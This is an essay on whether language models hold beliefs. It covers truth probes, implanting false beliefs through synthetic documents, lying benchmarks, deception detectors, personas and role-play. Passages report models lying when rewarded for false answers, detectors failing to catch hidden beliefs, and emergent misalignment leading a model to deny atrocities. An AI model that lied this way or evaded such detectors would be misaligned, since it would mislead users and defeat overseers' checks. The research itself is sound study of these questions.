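Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a feature that is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for punctuation marks used as eyes in typed faces, and for lines of code that draw eyes. "Eyes" is a better name for it than "the word *eye*", since many of these inputs don't contain the word. But the feature might represent eyes or text that people would take to be about eyes. A longer list of inputs wouldn't show which, because every input would be text. It would help more to know which predictions the feature improved during training, and why they were correct.

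Suppose researchers call a feature "true" because it is active for true statements and inactive for false ones, in a model whose training relied on human judges. They should then test it on popular misconceptions. If it is active for those as well, "widely accepted" would be a better name. The name matters because someone who thinks the feature tracks truth might use it to detect the model's false statements, and would miss the ones that people are most likely to miss themselves.

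Some of a model's states may not fit any familiar name. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of these states may be partly or wholly "alien", because training rewards models for things that never mattered to human beings. The state for *mine* in Othello-GPT is a mild example, since the researchers had first looked for *black* and *white*. A stranger case would be a feature that is active for recipes, prayers and assembly instructions because all three tend to continue with a command. A researcher who saw only the recipes would call it "cooking", but strengthening the feature might make the model produce prayers, which would suggest that the name was wrong.

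## When a state with content counts as a belief

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms. The bend has derived content, something like *it is 18°C in here*, because an engineer chose the strip to track the temperature. A cell in the visual cortex that fires at a boundary between light and dark may have original content about an edge. But neither the strip nor the cell believes what its state represents.

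Suppositions are a harder case. Someone might say, "Suppose Sydney is the capital of Australia. Then parliament would meet near the harbour." Her thought has the same content as the belief of a person who thinks Sydney is the capital, and she reasons from it in the same way. But she wouldn't book a flight to Sydney to watch parliament, as that person might.

### What belief adds

Beliefs and desires together guide action. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein note that nearly every theory of belief combines internal representations with dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have such representations, but they call the evidence about dispositions inconclusive, because a model's outputs may not be stable enough to count as promoting goals. But a role in action can't be all that distinguishes beliefs from other states with content, since the thermostat's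 strip also helps control the heating.

The bimetallic strip in a thermostat has only one function, as does the inner state of Dretske's trained rat. But the belief that Canberra is the capital can combine with any number of other beliefs to support new conclusions, such as where a friend who works in parliament probably lives.

Beliefs also respond to evidence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they go on looking unequal after you have measured them. Your visual system still represents one line as longer, but you no longer believe it.

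Suppositions also have inferential links and are easy to drop, but nobody takes a supposition as true. A person relies on her beliefs unconditionally when she decides what to do and judges other claims. Philosophers describe this as a difference in attitude, since a belief and a supposition can have the same content.

Writers often report claims they don't accept, so a language model has to handle the same content under different attitudes. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) gave models short passages in which a character believes an object is one colour when it is really another. It concludes that a model keeps both colours in the same kind of internal slot, and that the difference between the believed colour and the real one lies in how later computation selects one of them.

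*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related finding by an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments. The system told models that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, although the final is actually in New Jersey. It then asked either where the final is or what James believes. In the small model Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) cut accuracy on questions about stated beliefs from 0.86 to 0.34. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on questions about the facts from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 1.00.

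So a model can have separate mechanisms for reporting what someone thinks and for reporting how things are. The World Cup experiment is better evidence than the colour passages that models take anything as true, because "reality" in the colour passages is only what the passage says. A model could answer correctly by only supposing that the passage is true.

### Four standards for language models

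Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what a researcher should look for inside a model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't be paid if it wins. Researchers can, however, read and alter every activation in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker that tags sentences as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. They propose four standards that such a marker can meet to varying degrees.

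The first is accuracy. The marker should mostly be right on questions that the model should be able to answer, because a model's true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs so well. Davidson similarly argued that you can't begin to work out what a foreign speaker believes unless you assume that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the marker be reasonable given what the model has read, but this would be much harder to test.

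The second is coherence. The marker should tag a sentence the same way when someone rewords it, tag its negation the opposite way, and also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Otherwise there would be no single way the model takes the world to be. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent marker shouldn't tag both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true.

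Uniformity, the third standard, requires that the same method of reading the marker work for cities, numbers and job applicants. It is meant to let researchers read off beliefs on subjects they haven't tested. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Uniformity therefore seems more like a condition for finding beliefs easily than for having them. A person has beliefs about both faces and arithmetic, even though her brain may well store the two kinds of facts differently.

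The last standard is use, meaning that the model should rely on the marker as a person relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the model uses the marker. The test is harder to interpret when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

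A state can meet some of these standards but not others. Dretske counted the trained rat's state C as a belief about the light. C does well on accuracy and use but fails on coherence, since the rat presumably has no related states for *the light is off or the buzzer is on*.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a less clear-cut case. They had the model gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason about a move, probes on its activations classified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, in situations outside the probes' training data. But in three cases the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked the way it had chosen.

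Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice in the middle of its reasoning. Adding an activation pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Adding a sentence to the written reasoning that said the second-choice action was correct usually switched the model's preference to that action, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when the model was at least 95% sure of its original choice. The researchers point out that the failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the information in its activations. The added pattern also concerned actions rather than the key or the door, so the experiment largely leaves untested whether the model uses its states about those objects.

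None of the four standards requires a particular history. A network that got its weights by chance would meet them as well as a trained network with the same weights. History matters only as evidence, because testers need to know roughly what a model was trained on before they can say which questions it should get right. But the standards also rest on the assumption that the marker means *true* and not something that usually goes with truth. Whether it does is a question about content, so someone who thinks content depends on history can accept all four standards as further conditions that a state with the right history must meet to count as a belief.

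### The search for a direction that marks truth

The early attempts to find such a marker each relied on one standard. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy. They trained a probe on activations for sentences that people had labelled true or false, and it did well on new sentences of the same kind. In 2022, Burns and colleagues had relied on coherence and used no labels. Their probe gave a probability *p* to a statement and *q* to its negation, and they trained it to make this quantity small:

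(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, so 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01 while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. But truth isn't the only property that belongs to just one member of each pair, and "true in the Sherlock Holmes stories" would satisfy both terms nearly as well.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods and found that neither worked reliably on negated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell's sentences had included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". Adding negated sentences to one set of common facts lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probe had been trained on some other negated sentences.

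Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show what was probably going wrong. They trained a separate linear probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and scored each probe by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on sentences of this kind. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about zero, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones.

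A probe can separate true sentences about cities from false ones by tracking only whether the city and the country go together. Such a probe gives a high score to "Paris is in France", but also to "Paris is not in France". This problem disappeared in the middle layers, where a probe trained only on plain sentences also worked on negated ones. The early layers seem to encode the association, and later layers the meaning of the whole sentence. Simple facts became readable in early layers, but sums and counting problems only in later ones.

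Later probes detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes that Marks and Tegmark built in 2023 with a decoder that saw only the words. Both were trained on plain and negated sentences about cities and tested on negated translations from Spanish. The word decoder scored 0.50, which is chance, and the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. The probes did much worse when trained on sentences saying that one number is larger than another and tested on sentences with "smaller". The probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 got 55% right, and the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model got only 7%, as one would expect if it had learned to check whether the first number was larger.

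Recent studies disagree about how far a truth direction generalises. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on various question-answering tasks and found that most pointed in quite different directions and failed on one another's tasks. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a broad exam than probes trained on the exam itself.

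*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reconciles these results. A model may have some directions that mark truth on most subjects and others that mark it on only one, and a probe trained on a single subject picks up a mixture of the two. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. They scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, but a probe trained on all of these together worked on all of them. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore poor evidence that the model has no general marker of truth.

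The evidence that models use such a marker is mixed. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), an experiment in 2023 made models more truthful by pushing their activations along a truth direction. Ying and colleagues found smaller and more mixed effects in Llama-3.1-8B. They divided the probability of the right answer to a factual question by that of a wrong one. Pushing along directions specific to one subject raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Neither had much effect when the model already favoured the wrong answer.

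The general direction does best on uniformity and worst on use, which counts against the hope that one marker will meet all four standards. Ying and colleagues suggest that this direction may be a mixture of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect what the model writes. If so, the model's beliefs may be piecemeal, and the single direction may be mainly a convenience for the people reading them.

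### True, commonly asserted or likely to be approved

To train a truth probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. Such statements tend to have other things in common. They are easy to check online, most people accept them, and a human judge would approve of them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore warn that a probe which performs perfectly on these statements might be tracking any of these properties. Only less typical statements can separate the possibilities:

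| Statement | True | Commonly asserted | Likely to be approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon | No | Yes | Often |
| A correct but little-known result in chemistry | Yes | No | If the judge can check it |
| A false opinion, repeated to the person who holds it | No | No | Often |

Most training sets for probes consist of statements like the first, along with their opposites. Ying and colleagues tested something closer to the last row. They asked a model science questions, then asked them again after the user claimed expertise and named an answer, and collected the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth barely detected the switch. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, they scored 0.74 before post-training and 0.62 after it.

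This could be because post-training moved the marker from *true* towards *approved*, but a simpler explanation is that a model that changes its answer may also have changed what it takes to be true. The user in these questions might say that he has a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley, and an expert's opinion is evidence. If that evidence changes what the model takes to be true, a marker of what it takes to be true should change as well.

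In another test, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against the request. A probe that tracked only truth should have ranked these statements in exactly the wrong order, and one that tracked only what the user expected should have ranked them correctly. The probes scored close to chance, which matches neither prediction.

On a historical theory, the right reading also depends on what training rewarded. If the training history supports the reading *commonly asserted*, the model could still have beliefs, but they would be about what people say.

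### Beliefs implanted by training

A more direct way to study belief is to give a model a new one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.3-70B believe 24 false claims. Some were plausible (a golfer turned down a contract in 2022) and some were absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They compared three methods: asserting the claim in a persuasive prompt, editing particular weights, and training the model further on invented documents. The training data combined 40,000 articles, textbooks and other documents that took the claim for granted with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

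Their tests resemble the conditions philosophers place on belief. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it would use the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether it would hold on to the claim, they told it that it had just learned something false. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

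Editing the weights mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Models trained on the documents used the claim, defended it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, except when the claim was absurd. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it to physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false.

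Ordinary truth probes didn't distinguish the prompted models from the trained ones. In both, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. A prompted model that drops a claim under pressure seems to have been only supposing it. These probes may therefore detect what a model treats as true for the moment, which isn't always what it believes.

Slocum and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 ordinary facts, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects to see whether they could classify the last. The probes identified most of the false claims, but none of the most plausible ones and only two of the five in the next most plausible category. Even when a probe identified a claim as false, the model may not have disbelieved it, because one of these probes responded partly to how normal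 a statement was, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

Beliefs should respond to evidence, so resistance to argument alone is not a clear sign of deep belief. A model that never gave up the claim about cakes would have a dogma. Dogmas are still beliefs, so this doesn't undermine the experiment, but a test of robustness should be paired with one in which the model ought to give up a claim.

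In the cake example, it is also unclear whether the state is about cakes or documents. Cakes baking at 450°F never explained any model's success. Training rewarded the prediction of documents that gave that temperature, so the state's content could equally well be *documents like these give 450°F*. The best reason to think the state is about cakes is that the model set the oven to 450°F.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, worked from Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that a core belief such as *I am incapable* shapes what a person notices, how she explains events and whether she tries. They trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from one of six core beliefs, and never stated the belief they wanted to implant. They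 then gave the models a questionnaire by clinicians with 96 situations, each with six replies to choose from, one for each belief.

The analysis covered only types of question that weren't in the training, such as why something happened or what the model would do next. The share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model. When a model chose a reply with the same tone as its trained belief, negative or positive, the reply matched that particular belief about half the time, compared with a third by chance, so the training did more than make replies generally more negative or positive.

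The training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained to think themselves incapable could answer about as many factual questions correctly as models trained to think themselves capable. But when "I don't know" was an option, the first group chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions could answer correctly. The state produced by training worked as we would expect a belief to, since it combined with other states and changed what the model did with them.

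Other results fit the word "belief" less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, much of the effect was a preference for certain replies whatever the situation. After Wu and colleagues corrected for this, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer specifically favoured the trained belief. They also didn't test whether contrary evidence would change the models' answers. They use "belief" functionally, for a pattern of responses, and a persistent mood might produce much of the same pattern. Describing the belief in a prompt reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. If these patterns are enough for belief, a model can acquire a belief without being trained to have it.

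### Errors, guesses and lies

Suppose a model outputs the false statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Whether this is an error, a guess or a lie depends on what the model believes. It is an error if the model believes the statement, a guess if the model has no settled view, and a lie if the model believes the capital is Canberra and intends to mislead.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this distinction into a test. They asked models about a fact three times in a neutral way, added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no, and recorded "no belief" if the answers conflicted. They then put the same question in a setting that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement, and counted a lie if the answer contradicted the belief. They avoided prompts with new evidence, so that a model had no reason to change its belief. Among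 the models of early 2025, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It measures hallucination by how often a model gives a false answer to a plain question, and lying by how often it does so when it knows the answer and has been given a reason to say something else.

An intention to mislead is harder to establish than a belief. *Telling FIBS* (2026) leaves out intention and looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. It accepts any of several grounds for attributing a belief, including the model's answers to neutral questions. It also accepts historical evidence that the model predicts some body of training text well and could do so only by absorbing the claim. This is reasonable evidence, but a model can also predict a text well by learning what such texts say,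 without believing it. The model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems and then called it false had clearly learned the law, but it is hard to tell whether the model believed it.

Neutral questions also have a weakness. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that models' beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context. A model might believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but believe that Sydney is the capital in the middle of a long conversation or while playing a role. If it then said that Sydney is the capital, it would contradict its earlier belief without lying.

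Researchers would like to avoid these difficulties by reading beliefs from activations, but so far this works poorly in the most important case, when a model's beliefs contradict what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs of this kind and confirmed the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie. Only a detector that used the written reasoning did well, with an accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage, because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

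Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used truth probes to check whether models mean it when they deny being sentient. Because the probes might just predict the model's next word, they included training examples in which a prompt told the model always to answer "yes" or always "no", and questions about making weapons, where a model probably has knowledge that post-training encourages it to deny. The probes gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful.

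This finding depends on what the probes track. If post-training rewarded denials of sentience and the probes tracked approval, the denials would look sincere whatever the model believed. The questions about weapons reduce this worry, because their approved answers differ from the presumed truth. But they help only if the model marks claims about its knowledge and claims about its experience in the same way, and other studies have questioned whether it does.

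Even a reliable marker wouldn't always separate an error from a true belief about something else. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and a model still answered "Warsaw" when asked to name the capital. If the model's state represents Warsaw as the capital, the answer expresses a false belief. If the state represents what people usually write, the answer is just as false and misleading, but the belief behind it is true.

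## Beliefs inferred from behaviour, and who holds them

Researchers can use probes to look for beliefs inside a model, or they can infer beliefs from what the model says and does, as people usually do with one another. If a model believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, this should affect both the probability it reports and its decisions about the patient. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, could predict its other answers about the same case.

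### One number behind sixteen answers

The study used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model read a short profile of a real person from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether that person had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about two versions of a social science experiment and had to judge which produced the higher average result.

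The model answered 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, such as the patient having kidney disease, and the other 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decision questions specified a standard in one of three ways. The model might be told to screen anyone whose probability of disease was at least 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or to decide whether to accept a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. For someone who cares only about the average result, all three set the same threshold, since at a probability of 20% the bet's average gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.

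A single number could encode any 16 answers if the rule for reading it were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore used a very simple rule. If *z* is the model's inferred degree of belief, then for each decision

log-odds of "yes" = *b* × (log-odds of *z* − log-odds of *t*).

The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The threshold *t* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no, and *b* measures how sharply it switches between them. If *t* is 0.2 and *b* is 3, the model screens a patient about 83% of the time when *z* is 0.3, but about 8% when *z* is 0.1.

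They estimated *t* and *b* from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

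Smolin and Wilder also fitted the method to two kinds of case and tested it on the third, using a kind of question it hadn't been fitted to. It still worked for the strongest models. Weaker models were less consistent. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, although their answers still rose and fell with the inferred number. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities.

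### What the number is about

This is good evidence for an interpretationist, who holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best predict its behaviour. It also partly answers Wilder's own worry that any behaviour looks rational if we assume strange enough beliefs, because a simple rule predicted answers that hadn't been used to infer the belief. But the evidence covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, and Block's lookup table would pass the same test if its stored replies were consistent. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

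A defender of historical theories can accept the results too, and ask what *z* is about. Smolin and Wilder treat it as a degree of belief about kidney disease because their questions mention kidney disease. Suppose doctors tend to overlook the disease in thin patients, and medical texts reflect this. For a thin patient at high risk, a model that tracked doctors' opinions would have a low *z*, while one that tracked the disease would have a higher *z*. In both models, the 16 answers could be perfectly consistent with one another.

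Comparing *z* with the patients' real diagnoses would help, especially in cases that doctors usually get wrong. Someone who holds a historical theory of content would also want to know what training rewarded.

The number is also a summary of the model's answers rather than a state of the model, and there may be no single activation that corresponds to it. Historical theories attribute content to states, so they can't be used to determine what the number is about until someone finds the states that produce the answers.

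### Paris, New York and an encyclopedia

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for such states to test a proposed indicator of consciousness that requires beliefs to guide action. They don't claim that the models are conscious. They asked models questions such as "What is the capital of France?", often after a false claim that it is New York, and let the models reason before answering.

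The researchers tested whether an activation encoded Paris by copying it from the model's reasoning into a second run of the same model, where it replaced *x* in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They counted the activation as encoding Paris if the second run mentioned Paris. They used the share of activations that passed this test to measure how dominant Paris was, and subtracted the share for New York to see which answer was ahead. The table gives the median difference over 300 such questions. Positive numbers mean the true answer was ahead.

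| What came before the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.45 | +0.61 |
| "New York is a city" | +0.34 | +0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | +0.27 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* | −0.40 | +0.20 |

Just mentioning New York had a small effect, and claiming it was the capital had a much larger one. The claim also had more influence when it came from a more reliable source, as we would expect if these states respond to evidence.

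The researchers then took an activation that encoded the answer the model had rejected and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. Across two models and two tasks, this shifted the balance between the answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Noise and unrelated activations had no similar effect. But any shift in the intended direction counted as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same. This is a much easier test than the one in the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, where an added pattern had to produce a particular action.

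The experiment shows that these states influence answers, but it is doubtful that they are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that arises in response to an input, and say that the model needn't hold it to be true. On this definition, someone thinking hard about why New York is *not* the capital might have a strong belief about New York. Averaging over a whole stretch of reasoning reduces this problem, but a model told to treat the user as authoritative could still just be supposing that the user was right.

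### Who the believer is

Suppose a user convinces a chatbot that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków. For the rest of the conversation, the chatbot directs people who want to visit the Polish government to Kraków. In other conversations, the same model still sends them to Warsaw. If the believer is the model, meaning its trained weights, it seems to believe both that the capital is Kraków and that it is Warsaw. If each conversation has its own believer, there is no contradiction.

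Smolin and Wilder measured how much models vary in this way. They had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. But answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict those that followed another. So the weights seem to provide a shared starting point from which conversations diverge.

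Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare candidates for what holds a model's beliefs. A particular computer is a poor candidate, because a company may spread one conversation over several servers and run many conversations on each. They think the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, is a better candidate. Jonathan Birch had objected that little connects the steps of a conversation except the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model stores lists of numbers for every token it processes and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, each of the 80 layers stores 8 sets of these lists per token, so when the model processes token 101, it can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 stored signals from the first 100 tokens.

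When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds these signals from the transcript. Birch could say this proves his point, since the transcript and the weights are enough to restore everything. But the replies still depend on the signals while the conversation is running, and a different model would build different signals from the same transcript. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models contains two minds, one after the other. Chalmers prefers to say one believer, which he calls a thread, continues through the switch.

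The remaining candidates are personas, stable characters a model can adopt. Researchers have found directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as malice and flattery. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and found that four dimensions explained 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2. The main dimension ran from the usual helpful assistant to more fantastical characters.

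Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment using a conversation in which a model had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. They edited only the signals stored from the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona, and then asked the model who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it, although the transcript was the same.

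One might therefore say that the believer changes when the persona does, even within a conversation. But the new persona can use everything the old one learned, so it looks more like the same believer in a different mood. Treating a persona as a single believer across all its conversations brings back the contradiction about Kraków, because the helpful assistant is present in both conversations. Beckmann and Butlin reply that people also believe different things at different times because they have had different experiences. The comparison is weak because people can usually remember what they used to think, while the assistant in one conversation has no access to the other.

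### Playing Darwin

If personas had their own beliefs, a model playing Charles Darwin might believe what Darwin believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this with ten historical figures and five typical characters from the past. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

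They gave Llama 3.3 70B these personas in several ways, including a prompt and further training on 300 answers in character. They also tried a longer form of character training, which used a written description of the character's outlook and the character's reflections on itself. For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice. Narrow training like this can make a model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

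Truth probes then measured how far the relevant false statements had moved on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 is typical of true ones. In separate tests, someone asked the model whether it was sure of a false statement it had already asserted, or the model had to answer a question that depended on the statement.

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
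|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because its probe result is for claims such as denials of historical atrocities, while its other results cover a wider range of claims.

After training on answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but it usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often without dropping the role. It wasn't just giving way to any challenge, because 65% of the time it defended true statements that the character would have accepted. The model's behaviour resembles that of an actor who knows that the lines are false. The longer character training made the model much more committed to what it said, but still changed the probe results only modestly.

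The probes may track how plausible or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. But the model was more likely to defend statements with higher scores, which is some evidence that the two kinds of test measure related things. The correlation was weak, at about 0.21.

Beckmann and Butlin take these results to show that Darwin is a shallow role on top of the assistant persona, whereas emergent misalignment brings out a different persona. If so, counting believers by persona doesn't require a new believer for every character a model can play.

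### When the marker changes sides

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a larger effect from conversation alone. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers, the probe's classifications reversed. This suggested that the probe was tracking the expected answer rather than the true one, so they trained a new probe with examples from opposite day included.

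The new probe still reversed in some conversations. In one, the model appeared to claim that it had spiritual powers and finally that it was a god. By the end, the probe rated the wrong answers to questions about these claims as more factual than the right ones, but its ratings for basic science hardly changed. Replaying a script that the model had not written had the same effect. When two models in a script argued over whether they were conscious, the ratings reversed each time the speaker changed. A story that was clearly science fiction had much less effect.

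Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, because a real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every speaker. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a prompt to play Darwin barely changed the probe readings in the role-play experiment. The two studies used different models, and a long conversation may draw a model further into a role than a prompt does. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a few conversations. Because they took their readings after the model had been given an answer, they couldn't check whether the measured states had caused any answers.

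The result means that a probe used to read beliefs from activations may be unreliable by the end of a conversation if it was fitted at the start. A historical theorist could explain the reversal by saying either that the state kept its content and the model misrepresented the facts, or that the probe never found a state about truth.

### Beliefs formed after training

Historical theories apply most easily to what training stored in the weights, such as information about Warsaw. But the weights don't change while the user talks about Kraków, and nothing in the model's training selected a state to represent the claim that Kraków is the capital of Poland.

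Millikan's derived functions could fill this gap, as they do for the chameleon's new skin pattern. In Roloff's example, when someone hears about democracy for the first time, their mechanisms for forming concepts produce a concept with the new function of collecting information about democracy. Beliefs, including false ones, get their functions in the same way, as long as the mechanism forms them in roughly the way it formed true beliefs in the past. But the mechanism must have a history of selection.

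Training plausibly selects mechanisms of this kind in language models. Suppose a story says that Anna put her keys in a drawer, and later that she went back to the drawer to get them. A model can predict the second "drawer" better if it tracks what the story has said about the keys. Over many stories, training would favour a mechanism that produces states to match whatever the text says. The state about Kraków could then have a derived function, even though no training text said that the capital had moved.

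But this function is to match the text. The mechanism works equally well for Anna and her keys, even though they don't exist. So the new state may represent only that *according to this conversation, Kraków is the capital*, which is closer to a supposition than to a belief about Poland. For it to be a belief about Poland, training would have to favour using a conversation's claims because they are true. Developers could do this by giving a model documents that are sometimes wrong and rewarding only answers that match the facts. The stronger influence of *Britannica* compared with Reddit might be a sign of such a mechanism, but a model could also learn to favour *Britannica* from the way people write about the two sources.

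On Millikan's theory, the new state also needs a consumer, so a state that nothing later uses would have no content, however easily a probe could read it. According to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models can form representations of meanings defined in a prompt and still be unable to use them reliably in later tasks, although the most advanced models did somewhat better. The chatbot that sends people to Kraków meets Millikan's requirement, because its later answers depend on what the user said.

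Personas raise a different difficulty. Post-training deliberately shapes the helpful assistant, so the states that guide it have a suitable history. But the malicious model came to deny atrocities only as a by-product of learning to give bad medical advice. A historical theorist can still say that its false beliefs are about those atrocities, because the states involved could have got their content from earlier training. The later training would then have changed which claims the model accepts, but not the content of those states.

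The believer might also be a larger system that includes both the model and its saved notes. Suppose the chatbot saves a note that Poland's capital is now Kraków and reads it at the start of every conversation. The system would keep the information even if the company replaced the model, and it could correct the note by checking a government website. The note's words have derived content. But if training rewarded the model for writing notes that later led to correct answers, the notes would also have a function within the system, and the model would be both their producer and their consumer. Without such training, a note would be more like a message left in one conversation to be read in another, and whether the whole system believed it would depend on what the model did after reading it.
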